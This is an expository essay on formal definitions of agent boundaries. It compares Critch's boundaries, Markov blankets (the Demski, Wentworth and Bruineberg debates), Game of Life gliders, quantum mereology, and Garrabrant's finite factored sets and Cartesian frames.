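One of Garrabrant's disagreements with Critch, which he called a philosophical nitpick, is about where the boundary belongs. Critch's four components never overlap, so the boundary is a separate component, while Garrabrant wants it to be part of the agent and the environment at once. With three free switches, the difference is only in notation. Critch would write V × B × E, which has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and the thick frame's sum also gives 8. With the main switch, though, Critch's product still has eight combinations for only five possible states, and he assumes that combinations and states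 match one-to-one. He would have to count the three impossible combinations as states and assign them zero probability.

**The split between active and passive.** Garrabrant first proposed defining the active boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive boundary as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. Together these would cover the boundary, but they might overlap. Critch answered that his wording already allows for mixed cases, because a feature only has to be *primarily* controlled by one side. Given a list of the boundary's fine-grained features, he would use the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing credit among contributors, to work out how much of each feature's behavior is due to the viscera and how much to the environment. Every feature would then go to A or to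 P.

Garrabrant admitted that he had been responding to an older draft and that the published post was close to what he wanted, but he still found the clean split unrealistic. He replied that one can always define two groups, but they may not be natural ones, since some parts of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. For example, if one person pushes a door from inside and another pushes it from outside, Critch's rule makes the door an action when the person inside is responsible for 51% of its movement and a perception when that share is 49%. Critch's answer also starts from a list of features, and he acknowledged that how to get such a list is a separate question.

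**Physical nodes.** Garrabrant prefers features of the world to nodes in a diagram here too, but he conceded that Critch could express something important only with nodes, because finite factored sets could not yet represent which way information flows.

**Linear time.** Critch's model treats time as a single sequence of moments. Garrabrant has avoided such models since 2016. He thinks they are especially risky for studying boundaries because he sees time and boundaries as nearly the same subject, since both are mostly about some things making other things independent. Critch acknowledges in his post that a linear sequence leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but maintains that the concept is still useful. His reply addresses a worry about physics more than it addresses Garrabrant's worry that the model assumes an order in time when a better theory would derive it. Still, Garrabrant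 wrote in *Boundaries vs Frames* that saying something interesting about boundaries with a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing.

"B makes V and E independent" means the same thing if we swap V and E, and Garrabrant conceded that he had been thinking about boundaries in this symmetric way. He had known this was a mistake, but he credited Critch's post with showing him how important a mistake it was. He wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* before seeing the final version of that post, and in a note under the essay he added that it did not take this problem seriously enough.

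The symmetric picture leaves out the direction of causation, as the switches that match nine times in ten show. The switch b might control both v and e. Or e might be a light outside, b a sensor that detects it, and v a memory of what the sensor detected. Or v might be a decision, b the button that carries it out, and e a lamp. If each link works nine times in ten, all three cases give exactly the same probabilities for the eight states, and b is a Markov blanket in all of them, so we can't tell from the independence whether b senses or acts. Critch recovers the difference by comparing the environment at one step with the system at the next, which relies on the linear time that Garrabrant dislikes.

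### An agent that moves

Demski published a more basic objection in 2023, crediting it to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket in a Bayesian network is a fixed set of nodes, but agents move.

Suppose a strip of grass has three cells, with a variable for what each cell contains at each moment. A grasshopper sits in the middle cell at time 1, and by time 2 it has jumped left or right, depending on where a shadow fell. We want to choose which variables at time 2 count as inside the grasshopper's boundary. If we choose the left cell, the boundary contains only air whenever the grasshopper jumps right, and choosing the right cell has the same problem when it jumps left. Choosing both cells always includes a cell of air, and choosing neither always leaves the grasshopper out. Some of these sets may well have Markov blankets around them, but none contains exactly the grasshopper in both cases.

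Waiting to see which way it jumps doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, which covers both jumps. Once we know the value of every variable, there is nothing left to learn, so every set of variables trivially makes the others independent.

The argument applies to things whose movements depend on what happens around them, and Demski points out that this includes almost everything we would want to call an agent. It doesn't apply to a stone, or to anything else whose path is predictable, because we can choose the cells along that path in advance. To build a different network, with a variable for the grasshopper at each moment wherever it is, we must already have picked out the grasshopper, so we no longer need a blanket to find it.

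John Wentworth, who had long argued that Markov blankets are important for this kind of problem, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes two parts of the world independent, not just a set of nodes, and it can be constructed from other variables. "How bright it is where the grasshopper is" is such a variable. Its value is the brightness of the left cell when the grasshopper is on the left, and the brightness of the right cell when the grasshopper is on the right. It therefore has a value in every possible state and always describes the grasshopper's current location.

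Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He reported that Eisenstat was also "somewhat satisfied" but saw further questions. The arrows in a network show which nodes cause which, and a constructed variable is not one of those nodes. Giving up nodes may therefore make it impossible to distinguish inputs from outputs. Critch needs this distinction, and Demski also finds it appealing in a definition of agent boundaries. One commenter suggested building a second, coarser causal model on top of the physical one, so that interventions in the two models correspond.

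Critch's formalism may already avoid part of this problem. As another commenter observed, Critch defines the boundary as a function of the whole state of the world, so the boundary can consist of different cells in different states. Calculating infiltration and exfiltration requires only the order of the time steps, not arrows between nodes, so it can also be done for constructed variables.

Wentworth thought that agent boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he raised a difficulty about where such variables come from. If we know which function of the world is the blanket, he wrote, then presumably we already know where the agent is, so the simplest version of the idea lacks a way to locate the agent. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

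Both points seem right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Defining the brightness around the grasshopper doesn't require knowing which cell it is in, but it does require a rule that finds the grasshopper in every possible state, and such a rule is already a way to recognize grasshoppers. Independence can help test a proposed rule, but too many candidates pass the test for it to produce one. For example, the complete state of the world passes as a blanket between any two things.

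### Which network?

The most detailed criticism of Markov blankets as boundaries concerns a different theory, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle describes living things as systems that minimize free energy, which is roughly an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are. Its supporters use Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends. Critch learned late in his writing that a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston divides a system almost exactly as he does, though he rejects the idea that organisms minimize surprise.

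Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature uses the name "Markov blanket" for two different things. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a model, and statisticians use it to identify which variables are relevant to an estimate. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They compare the two with the features of a map, where rivers correspond to something in the landscape but contour lines do not. They argue that the usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

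The main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013 to show how a boundary could emerge in a primordial soup. Particles move through a fluid under short-range forces, some mechanical and some electrochemical, and a third of the particles can't exert electrochemical force on the others. At the end of the run, Friston draws an arrow from one particle to another wherever the first affects the second electrochemically. He selects the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states. Their blanket consists of the particles that affect them, the particles they affect, and any other particles that affect those. Blanket particles with causes in the outside world count as sensory, and the rest count as active. Coloring the particles by type shows that the blanket forms a ring around the interior, much like a cell membrane.

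Bruineberg and colleagues find the ring unsurprising, because in a dense soup with short-range forces, only its neighbors affect a particle. They also ask why only electrochemical effects count toward the arrows when the simulation includes mechanical ones, and they note that a different threshold for drawing an arrow would produce a very different network. Someone must also specify what is inside before the procedure can find a boundary.

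Even with an agreed network, a blanket can include the wrong things. In the knee-jerk reflex, a doctor's hammer makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can fire the same neurons by deciding to kick. If we take the patient's motor command as the interior, its blanket includes the firing neurons, because they are a direct effect of the command. It also includes the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of that effect, just as the power surge was in the blanket of the motion in the house. The doctor's hammer is therefore part of the patient's boundary. If we take the spinal neurons as the interior instead, the blanket still includes the hammer, along with anyone who might move the leg by kicking it.

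Critch's version avoids this problem, at least if the time steps are short enough, because it doesn't depend on what we could infer from a common effect. It tests whether the patient's next state depends on the hammer's present state once we know the patient's present state, including that of the tendon the hammer strikes. If the tendon registers the blow at one step and the neurons fire at the next, the hammer can stay in the environment with no infiltration. But if each step lasts a second, the blow and the firing happen within the same step, and an ordinary reflex counts as infiltration. Critch mentions the resolution of the time steps as something to add later and doesn't think it is crucial, but in this example it determines whether the patient has an intact boundary.

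The same dependence on detail is the more serious of the two problems that Bruineberg and colleagues raise. One could object that their network is too crude because the hammer really strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Adding those nodes replaces the hammer in the blanket with the signal. But we have no rule for when to stop adding nodes. They quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who observes that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Scientists choose a network according to their data, their question and their computing power, and a different network has different blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that detecting a blanket is not enough to find the real edge of an agent.

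The journal published more than thirty commentaries with the article. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that using a modeling tool to support claims about reality is dangerous, but they object to dividing the two uses sharply and describe a continuum between them. In a fuller reply, the philosopher Mark Sprevak points out that averages are also features of a description, since only numbers have averages, yet we speak of someone's average coffee consumption as a fact about that person. We can do this because we have settled what to count and how. Supporters of Friston blankets likewise need to state which physical features matter. Sprevak agrees that they should be more open about this, but he doesn't think that relying on such assumptions makes the boundary arbitrary.

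Sprevak also thinks that any theory of agents should expect several boundaries that cut across one another, depending on which kinds of stability interest us. Andy Clark welcomes this in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. He argues that in living things the Markov property picks out more than one boundary and that these boundaries can change, which suits his view that a mind can extend into the body and its tools. Having several boundaries also fits Garrabrant's wish to reason with several frames at once.

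This is a good defense of using blankets to describe agents, but it offers little to someone who hopes to discover agents with them, because on Sprevak's account one has to decide what kind of agent is meant before asking where its boundary lies.

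## Does a world already split into objects give the answer away?

The previous examples searched for a boundary among objects that were already listed: particles in Friston's simulation, cells in the strip of grass, and nodes in each Bayesian network. A world model that comes with such a list is *pre-factored*. If the objects can take their states in any combination, the list already expresses the state space as a product, with one factor for each object. Garrabrant objected in 2022 that looking for boundaries in a pre-factored world is "starting with half the problem already done". Identifying atoms and identifying agents felt similar to him, because both pick out interesting features of the state space.

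Garrabrant added at once that the argument is "weaker than it sounds". His objection about half the problem concerns a list of objects that exists and is correct, and the worry is that such a list helps too much. He doesn't say that it makes finding the boundary trivial. He also makes two separate complaints, that the list we have may be wrong and that for most interesting problems we have none. Those are complaints about too little help, since even a list we do have may not contain the answer in any form if it is wrong.

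### Four premises

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. Finding an agent's boundary means finding structure in the state space.
2. A list of objects is already structure in the state space.
3. Finding the list and finding the boundary are tasks of one kind.
4. A theory that starts from the list does not explain the list.

The theory therefore leaves unexplained much of what it set out to explain.

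The first premise holds because a boundary has to determine what the world would be like if the agent acted differently and the environment stayed as it is. A set of atoms determines this only through the states the atoms can be in.

The second premise has a close parallel in the study of causes. Pearl's method can often infer which variables come before which, seemingly from statistics alone. Garrabrant argued in 2021 that this inference depends heavily on being given the variables. His example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from a wrong division of the case into causes and effects.

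If no variables are given, one could try every variable that the states allow, one for each partition of the set of worlds. The eight states of the three switches have 4,140 partitions. Many of the resulting variables determine one another. For example, anyone who knows how many switches are on also knows whether that number is even. Pearl's basic method can't handle variables linked this way, at least without data from experiments. A list of the three switches selects just three of the 4,140 partitions, so it clearly contributes information.

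### Finding a glider among known cells

Garrabrant's own reservation is about the third premise. Splitting a world into atoms means factoring its set of states, while drawing a boundary around some of the atoms means partitioning the set of atoms. The two tasks have different types of input and output, so a method for one is not automatically a method for the other. With twenty on-off cells, the first task is to find twenty ways of halving the set of 2²⁰ states so that together they tell all the states apart. The second is to label each of the twenty cells "inside" or "outside".

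This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Grouping the objects also factorizes the states, as it did in the railway crossing example, so the boundary is a coarser version of the factorization that came with the list. Someone with the right list doesn't yet know which coarser version is the agent's boundary, but does know that one of them is.

How much work remains after a world is split into objects depends on the agent. Labeling each of twenty cells as agent or environment allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 labelings, counting the two that put every cell on the same side. A computer can check them all quickly if someone supplies a test for the right one. But labeling each cell once assumes that the agent always occupies the same cells.

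John Conway's Game of Life is a good test case because nobody disputes what its objects are. It is a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) describes how an undisturbed glider regains its shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. By then it shares only one live cell with its starting position, and after eight steps it shares none.

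In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) uses the glider to work out what an agent could be in a world of this kind. Even deciding which cells the glider occupies at one moment is not trivial. It has five live cells, but an extra live cell beside them could change what happens next, so Biehl follows an analysis by Randall Beer that counts a surrounding layer of dead cells as part of the glider.

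Letting the labels change over time makes the search much larger. Twenty cells at five successive moments give a hundred variables and 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, or about 10³⁰. A labeling still can't define a glider in general, because the glider's path varies between histories, as the grasshopper's does. Biehl therefore represents an entity as a pattern that assigns particular states to particular cells at particular moments, rather than as a set of variables. Each of the hundred variables can be live, dead or left out of the pattern, which makes 3¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

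Few of these patterns deserve to count as things. One, for example, combines half a glider with half of a motionless block far across the grid. Biehl calls the choice among patterns the *problem of identity*, and suggests keeping those in which every part makes the rest more probable. A monkey's leg, for instance, raises the probability of the rest of a monkey much more than it raises the probability of a nearby tree trunk. He calls this definition tentative and does not propose what it means to have a goal. His thesis therefore does not fully define agents, even though it starts with the cells, their rules and the probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a list makes the problem trivial.

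Beck and Ramstead (2025) face the same difficulty in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, with a flame that burns along a fuse. They start with the small elements of the fuse, each of which has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having a blanket can't be what makes something an object. Earlier work on the free energy principle added the requirement that an object and its blanket always consist of the same elements. That rule excludes the flame, which keeps moving to new parts of the fuse, and admits any stretch of fuse, burning or not.

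Beck and Ramstead replace this rule with a preference for simplicity. Their algorithm labels each element as interior, boundary or environment, lets the labels change over time, and favors labels that give the whole system simple dynamics. They report that it correctly labeled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle (a desk toy with a row of swinging balls). Besides the list of elements, the algorithm needed a rule for preferring some groupings to others.

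But some lists do give the answer away. Biehl notes that one can rename the cells at each step so that a moving glider always occupies cells with the same names. This makes the update rules complicated, and the renaming fails if a stationary pattern in another history occupies one of the same cells. For a single glider on a known path, though, it works, and finding the boundary becomes as easy as it is for a stone. A list with an entry called "the glider" would make it easier still. The original cells and the renamed cells both correctly describe the same history, so a correct list can still have the agent built into it.

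### Borrowing the list from physics

A theory can use things it doesn't explain. An account of digestion, for example, can take molecules from chemistry. If physics supplies the list of objects, a theory of boundaries can use that list, and the fourth premise is true but doesn't undermine the theory.

This reply seems fair for a robot on a factory floor. Engineers can describe the robot and the floor as collections of parts without relying on any theory of agents. But the reply assumes that fundamental physics supplies a list of objects, and this is less clear in quantum mechanics.

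The state space of a quantum system is a *Hilbert space*, a space of vectors. When two systems combine, the dimensions of their spaces multiply, so two systems of dimension 2 form one of dimension 4. Loizeau and Sels (2024), in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, say that a description of a quantum system needs an initial state, a *Hamiltonian* (which fixes the possible energies and how the state changes over time), and a preferred way of splitting the space into subsystems. In their example, a mathematical transformation turns a chain of spins, which are tiny magnets, into a collection of particles called fermions. The two descriptions divide the same system into different parts.

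In physics, the division into system and environment "is usually taken as assumed", according to Carroll and Singh (2020), whose *Quantum Mereology* asks how to find it from the Hilbert space, the Hamiltonian and the initial state. Fields (2012), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, quotes the physicist Wojciech Zurek, who found it "far from clear" how to define systems when starting from the whole, and later adopted "systems exist" as an axiom. Fields argues that one can divide a Hilbert space consistently only if the parts don't interact. If he is right, a consistent division excludes any agent that affects its surroundings.

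An engineer can still list the parts of a robot, but taking the list of objects from physics can move the unexplained step instead of removing it. Garrabrant stresses that the physical list has no suitable entries for genes and algorithms.

Critch's approach suggests another reply. The components in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* need not be physical regions, so Critch isn't limited to a list of atoms. This deals well with wrong lists, because one can always propose a feature that the list lacks. But Critch takes the functions that pick out the components as given. Infiltration and exfiltration are then used to evaluate a division that someone has already proposed, and the fourth premise still applies to the source of that proposal.

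### How much does the list contribute?

We can try to measure Garrabrant's "half" on the three switches because the example is small. Of the 840 ways to factor their states into a two-state agent and a four-state environment, three make one switch the agent and the other two the environment. Choosing one of n equally likely candidates takes log₂ n *bits*, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the remaining candidates.

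| | Candidates | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 840 | log₂ 840 ≈ 9.7 |
| With the list | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 |
| Contributed by the list | | log₂ 280 ≈ 8.1 |

By this measure the list does about 84% of the work, so "half" was too modest. In larger worlds the share is greater. Take twenty on-off cells and an agent made of ten of them. The number of factorizations of the right shape is

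1,048,576! / (1,024! · 1,024!),

and singling one out takes about 19.4 million bits. With the list of cells, 184,756 groupings remain, which is 17.5 bits. The list would then have done more than 99.9999% of the work of finding an agent among twenty cells. After the trouble with the glider, that figure is hard to take seriously.

The calculation is wrong partly because it treats all the factorizations as equally plausible at the start, although almost all of them are arbitrary rearrangements that nobody would consider. It also assumes that the list is right. If the agent is instead the feature "r₁ and r₂ differ", the list narrows 840 candidates to three wrong ones, so its 8.1 bits are misleading.

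The number of candidates doesn't determine how hard it is to find the right one. In *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) wanted to split a system of N units, such as neurons, into two groups that carry as little information about each other as possible. There are 2^(N−1) − 1 possible splits, or about 550 billion for forty units. They estimated that trying every split would take 123 days, but a more efficient algorithm found the best one in about a second.

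The shortcut works because their measure, the mutual information between the two groups, is *submodular*. Write f(X) for the measure when X is one of the groups. If X is contained in a larger group Y, and z is a unit outside both, then

f(X with z added) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with z added) − f(Y).

Adding a unit to a group raises the measure at least as much as adding it to a larger group that includes the first group. An algorithm can use this property to rule out most splits without checking them. Other measures of how strongly a system holds together lack the property, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to work on them. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) tried it on two such measures and found that it still worked almost perfectly. The outlook is worse for Markov blankets. Detecting them is NP-hard in general, even when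 they stay still, according to Beck and Ramstead, so no known method is fast on every large case.

So grouping the same forty units can be easy or very hard, depending on what makes a grouping good. A question with few possible answers can also be harder than one with many. For example, police with two suspects in a murder need only one bit of information to identify the killer, but they may never solve the case.

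Suppose the three switches change one at a time, and an observer who doesn't know about them sees only eight unlabeled states and which states can follow which. If the observer draws the states as dots and the possible changes as lines, the diagram is a cube. Its edges run in three directions, one for each switch, so the observer can recover the whole list of switches, and with it the 8.1 bits. But the cube looks the same along all three directions, so the observer can never get the remaining 1.6 bits, which identify the agent's switch, from the diagram.

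### Starting with no list

If a list assumes too much, a theory could start with less. The minimum is a set of N states without objects, probabilities or laws, but this assumes too little.

A bare set of N states factors into an agent with a states and an environment with e states whenever N = a × e. The count that gave 840 factorizations for the switches becomes N! / (a! · e!), and there is no reason to prefer any of them. Any two can be drawn as grids with a rows and e columns. Replacing each state in the first grid with the state in the same position in the second permutes the states and turns the first factorization into the second. A bare set has no structure that a permutation could change, so any argument for the first factorization works equally well for the second.

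The size of the set does restrict which factorizations exist, but it does so erratically. Garrabrant counts 13,638,241 factorizations of a set of twelve states, allowing any number of factors, while a set of thirteen has only the trivial one. It would be strange if adding a state to a model could determine whether the world contains agents.

Quantum mechanics has the same problem. *Decomposition of a Quantum System Into Subsystems in Finite Quantum Mechanics* (Kornyak, 2021) starts from the fact that any Hilbert space whose dimension is a composite number factors into smaller spaces. The dimension alone gives no reason to choose a particular split.

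Sometimes a little extra structure is enough to pick out one division into parts. If two subsystems don't interact, every energy of the whole is the sum of one energy from each. Loizeau and Sels use this fact to look for subsystems. Take four states with energies 0, 1, 2 and 3. Of the three ways to factor them two by two, only one fits this rule, with one part contributing 0 or 1 and the other 0 or 2. If the energies are 0, 1, 3 and 7, none of the three fits, so any split leaves some interaction between the parts. Extra structure doesn't always help, though. Loizeau and Sels note that a system whose energies follow an exact bell curve has no preferred division into elementary parts.

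Every theory of boundaries therefore has to start with some structure, such as energies, probabilities, or a record of which states follow which. When Garrabrant set out to do without Pearl's list of variables, he still kept a probability distribution over the states. Someone who rejects lists of variables only because they assume structure would have to reject all of these too, and would be left with a bare set and no way to choose a boundary.

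The complaint against lists has to be more specific, and the weakened third premise makes it so. A list of freely combining objects is a factorization of the states, and so is the boundary that the theory is meant to find. A theory that derives the boundary from a list therefore makes a coarser factorization from a finer one. Probability distributions and sets of laws are not factorizations, so a theory that derives the boundary from probabilities produces something of a new kind.

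This version of the objection still stands. The second theory can claim to explain how small parts make up an agent, but not why the world has those parts. This limit doesn't make the theory trivial or empty, and the objection doesn't establish how much of the answer comes from the list.

How much it matters that the world is already split into objects depends on where the split came from. The rules of the Game of Life are stated only in terms of cells, and someone who had never seen a glider could write them down, so a method that finds gliders among the cells finds something the rules' author didn't need to know. But someone who models a chess game as Alice, Bob and the board has already identified the agents.

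## Deriving the factors instead of assuming them

*Finite factored sets*, which Garrabrant introduced in 2021, are the main attempt to infer a world's factors from probabilities. He modeled them on Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, but that theory needs a list of variables to start with.

Pearl infers an order of events from statistics. In the burglar alarm example, burglaries and power surges are independent but become dependent once we know the alarm has gone off. A common effect produces this pattern, while a common cause or a chain of causes doesn't, so the alarm must come after the other two. Pearl draws the result as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A rule called *d-separation* gives the independences that the graph implies.

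Garrabrant starts with only a finite set of worlds and their probabilities and counts every partition of the worlds as a variable. Many of these variables determine one another, and Pearl's graphs handle such deterministic relationships badly, so he replaces the graph with a product of factors.

### History, orthogonality and time

A finite factored set is a finite set of states S together with one of its factorizations, B. For the three switches, S has eight states and B has three factors, one for the position of each switch.

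A property here is any way of sorting the states into groups, so it can have more than two values. The *history* of a property X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X.

| Property | History |
|---|---|
| whether r₁ is on | {r₁} |
| whether r₁ and r₂ differ | {r₁, r₂} |
| whether r₂ and r₃ differ | {r₂, r₃} |
| how many switches are on | {r₁, r₂, r₃} |

A smallest set of factors that determines X always exists because every combination of factor values is a state. Suppose the factors in C determine X, and so do the factors in D. Changing the factors outside C leaves X the same, and so does then changing the factors outside D, so X depends only on the factors in both C and D. This argument fails if some combinations are missing. If two switches always match, either one alone determines whether the first is on, but {r₁} and {r₂} share no factor, so there is no smallest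 set.

Two definitions follow:

- X is *orthogonal* to Y if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and *strictly before* Y if h(Y) also has at least one more factor.

So whether r₁ and r₂ differ is orthogonal to r₃, but not to whether r₂ and r₃ differ, because both comparisons depend on r₂. And r₁ is strictly before "r₁ and r₂ differ".

This definition of time doesn't refer to a clock. In Pearl's graphs, X comes before Y if a path of arrows leads from X to Y. In a factored set, X comes before Y if everything that goes into X also goes into Y. Garrabrant proves that this is true exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. For example, anything unrelated to a cake is unrelated to the flour in it. The reverse isn't true, because the sugar is unrelated to the flour but affects the cake. The flour therefore comes strictly before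 the cake.

### The fundamental theorem

New information can make separate factors dependent on each other. If we toss two coins and learn only that they match, we can infer the second from the first. The history of X *given* an event is therefore the smallest set of factors that determines X within the event and that the event doesn't restrict jointly with the remaining factors. Given that the coins match, the history of the first coin contains both coins, because the event restricts them jointly. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for each value of Z, their histories given that value don't overlap.

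**Theorem.** X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent,

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z of the three properties.

The equation means that X and Y are independent given Z. The word "every" is essential because two properties can be independent under one distribution by accident. If the three switches are fair coins, "r₁ and r₂ differ" and "r₂ and r₃ differ" each have probability 0.5, and both hold with probability 0.25, so they are independent even though they share r₂. But if each switch is on with probability 0.9, each property has probability 0.18, and both hold with probability 0.09, instead of the roughly 0.03 that independence would require.

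The proof treats each probability as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factor values. If the equation holds for every distribution, the two sides must be the same polynomial. Polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible pieces in only one way. Each piece involves its own group of factors, so X and Y must depend on separate groups.

Real data come from a single distribution, so inferring orthogonality from an observed independence requires assuming that the independence isn't an accident. Pearl's method requires a similar assumption, called *faithfulness*.

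### Two properties and their difference

A world with two binary properties, X and Y, has four states. Let Z be the property that holds when exactly one of X and Y holds. If we consider only the set of states, it factors equally well into X and Y, X and Z, or Y and Z. Probabilities can favor one of these factorizations over the others. Suppose X holds with probability 0.3, Y holds with probability 0.6, and they are independent.

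| | Y (0.6) | not Y (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| X (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| not X (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Z holds in two of the cells, so its probability is 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. We can now test each pair.

| Pair | Probability that both hold | Product of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| X and Z | 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162 |
| Y and Z | 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.324 |

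X and Y are the only independent pair, which is enough to show that both come strictly before Z. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). X and Y are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in h(Y), and all of them must be in h(Z). The same argument shows that all of h(Y) is in h(Z). Since h(X) and h(Y) don't overlap and neither is empty, each is a strict subset of h(Z).

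Pearl's method, given only X and Z, would find two dependent variables and couldn't tell which came first.

Garrabrant applies the same reasoning to his symbol that is 0 or 1 and blue or green, with X as "green", Y as "1" and Z as "grue". When color and number are independent and the probabilities are uneven, color and number are primitive and grue is derived, regardless of which words a language has. If a printer instead chose color and grueness independently, number would be the derived property. Garrabrant thinks being primitive in this sense is part of what makes a concept good for thinking about the world.

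Now let all four states have probability 0.25. Each of X, Y and Z has probability 0.5, and any two of them hold together with probability 0.25, so all three pairs are independent and the probabilities don't favor one pair over another. No factored set can represent all three independences. If X were orthogonal to both Y and Z, its history would share no factors with theirs. But Y and Z together determine X, so h(X) would have to be empty and X could never vary.

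Garrabrant lists this as a major obstacle to one of his hopes for the theory, which was to find a causal order among logical statements from the probabilities a reasoner assigns them. He expects four equally likely possibilities to come up often in that setting.

The trouble begins before all four states are equally likely. A little algebra gives

P(X and Z) − P(X) · P(Z) = P(X) · (1 − P(X)) · (1 − 2P(Y)),

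which is zero whenever Y is a fair coin, whatever the probability of X. If Y is only nearly fair, the difference is too small to see without a lot of data. With P(X) = 0.3 and P(Y) = 0.6, about 120 observations would put the dependence between X and Z two standard errors from zero. With P(Y) = 0.49, it would take about 12,000.

### Room for hidden factors

Factoring the observed worlds directly often fails. A set of seven worlds, for example, has only the trivial factorization. Even when the number of worlds allows other factorizations, the properties that interest us are usually correlated, while factors have to be independent. Garrabrant therefore looks for a *factored set model*, which is a factored set S together with a function f from S to the set of observed worlds W. Several states in S can map to the same world, so the model can contain distinctions that nobody observes.

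One of his examples has three bits, which we can think of as a message. Ann sends a 0 or a 1, Ben hears it over a noisy line and repeats what he heard, and Carol hears Ben over another noisy line. Each of the eight worlds is one combination of the three bits. Once we know Ben's bit, Ann's and Carol's are independent. From this, we can't use Pearl's method to determine whether the message went from Ann to Carol, from Carol to Ann, or from Ben to both of them.

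Garrabrant's method can also use the property "Ann's bit and Ben's bit differ", even though no one listed it as a variable. Suppose Ann sends a 1 with probability 0.3 and the first line flips one bit in ten. The error rate is 10% whichever bit Ann sends, so errors are independent of her bit, but they depend on Ben's. In a hundred messages, Ben hears a 1 about 34 times, of which 7 are errors, and a 0 about 66 times, of which 3 are errors. As with X, Y and Z, Ann's bit must therefore come before Ben's. Garrabrant uses a few more independences and dependences to prove the complete order, in which the first bit comes before the second and the second before the third.

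His model for this example has three factors. The first is Ann's bit, and the second is whether the first line flips it. The third has three values: Carol hears a 0 whatever Ben said, hears a 1 whatever Ben said, or hears what Ben said. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states for eight worlds. If Ben and Carol both have a 1, no observer can tell whether Carol heard Ben or would have heard a 1 anyway.

Many other models fit the same facts, so Garrabrant concludes that one variable comes before another only if this holds in every model that fits. From the data on X, Y and Z, we can infer only that X comes before Z. X might still result from a hundred hidden factors.

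In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether a computer could always decide if a given order follows from a given list of independences, because he had no upper limit on the size of the models it would have to check. He also notes that a random map from a large factored set onto a small set of worlds will probably leave no useful independences. The probabilities might still carry some information. For example, three on-off factors have only three adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over eight worlds has seven, so most distributions couldn't have come from three such factors. The theorem also covers only finite sets. With infinitely many coins, "all heads" and "all tails" both depend on every coin, yet they are independent in any distribution that makes the coins independent, because at least one of them has probability zero.

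### A frame is a model with two factors

Since a factored set model of W with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without the labels "agent" and "environment", the definitions of history and time also apply to frames. (A multiplicative subagent similarly becomes one of three factors, and its team becomes a pair of them.)

In the umbrella frame with a forecast, one factor is the agent's policy and the other is the weather. The history of "it rains" contains only the weather, while the history of "the agent has an umbrella" contains both factors, so the rain is strictly before the umbrella. This order comes from the frame. The probabilities of the four worlds alone can't establish it, because a model where the weather responds to the umbrella could produce the same probabilities.

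Garrabrant thinks that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that frames mostly fail to. In a frame of a chess game between Alice and Bob, for example, each player's whole plan is one factor. Alice's first move depends only on her plan, but Bob's reply and everything after it depend on both plans. His reply and her second move therefore have the same history, and neither is strictly before the other. A factored set can instead split Alice's plan into two factors, her first move and her rule for choosing the second, with Bob's rule for replying as the third.

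| Event | History |
|---|---|
| Alice's first move | {her first move} |
| Bob's reply | {her first move, his rule} |
| Alice's second move | {her first move, his rule, her rule} |

The three events now come in the right order. With two factors, a history can grow only once, and each additional factor lets it grow one more time.

Garrabrant also uses factored sets to redefine observation. An agent observes an event if the agent's choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, given that the event doesn't happen, to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event is certain. With the forecast, the agent's policy divides into a part for rain and a part for sun, and each part matters only in its own weather.

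An agent can see something and still not meet these conditions. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the agent can see the million dollars. The first condition fails, because the predictor's decision to put the money there depends on what the agent would choose. In another puzzle, counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. If the agent sees tails, the second condition fails, because the agent's willingness to pay affects what it would have got on heads.

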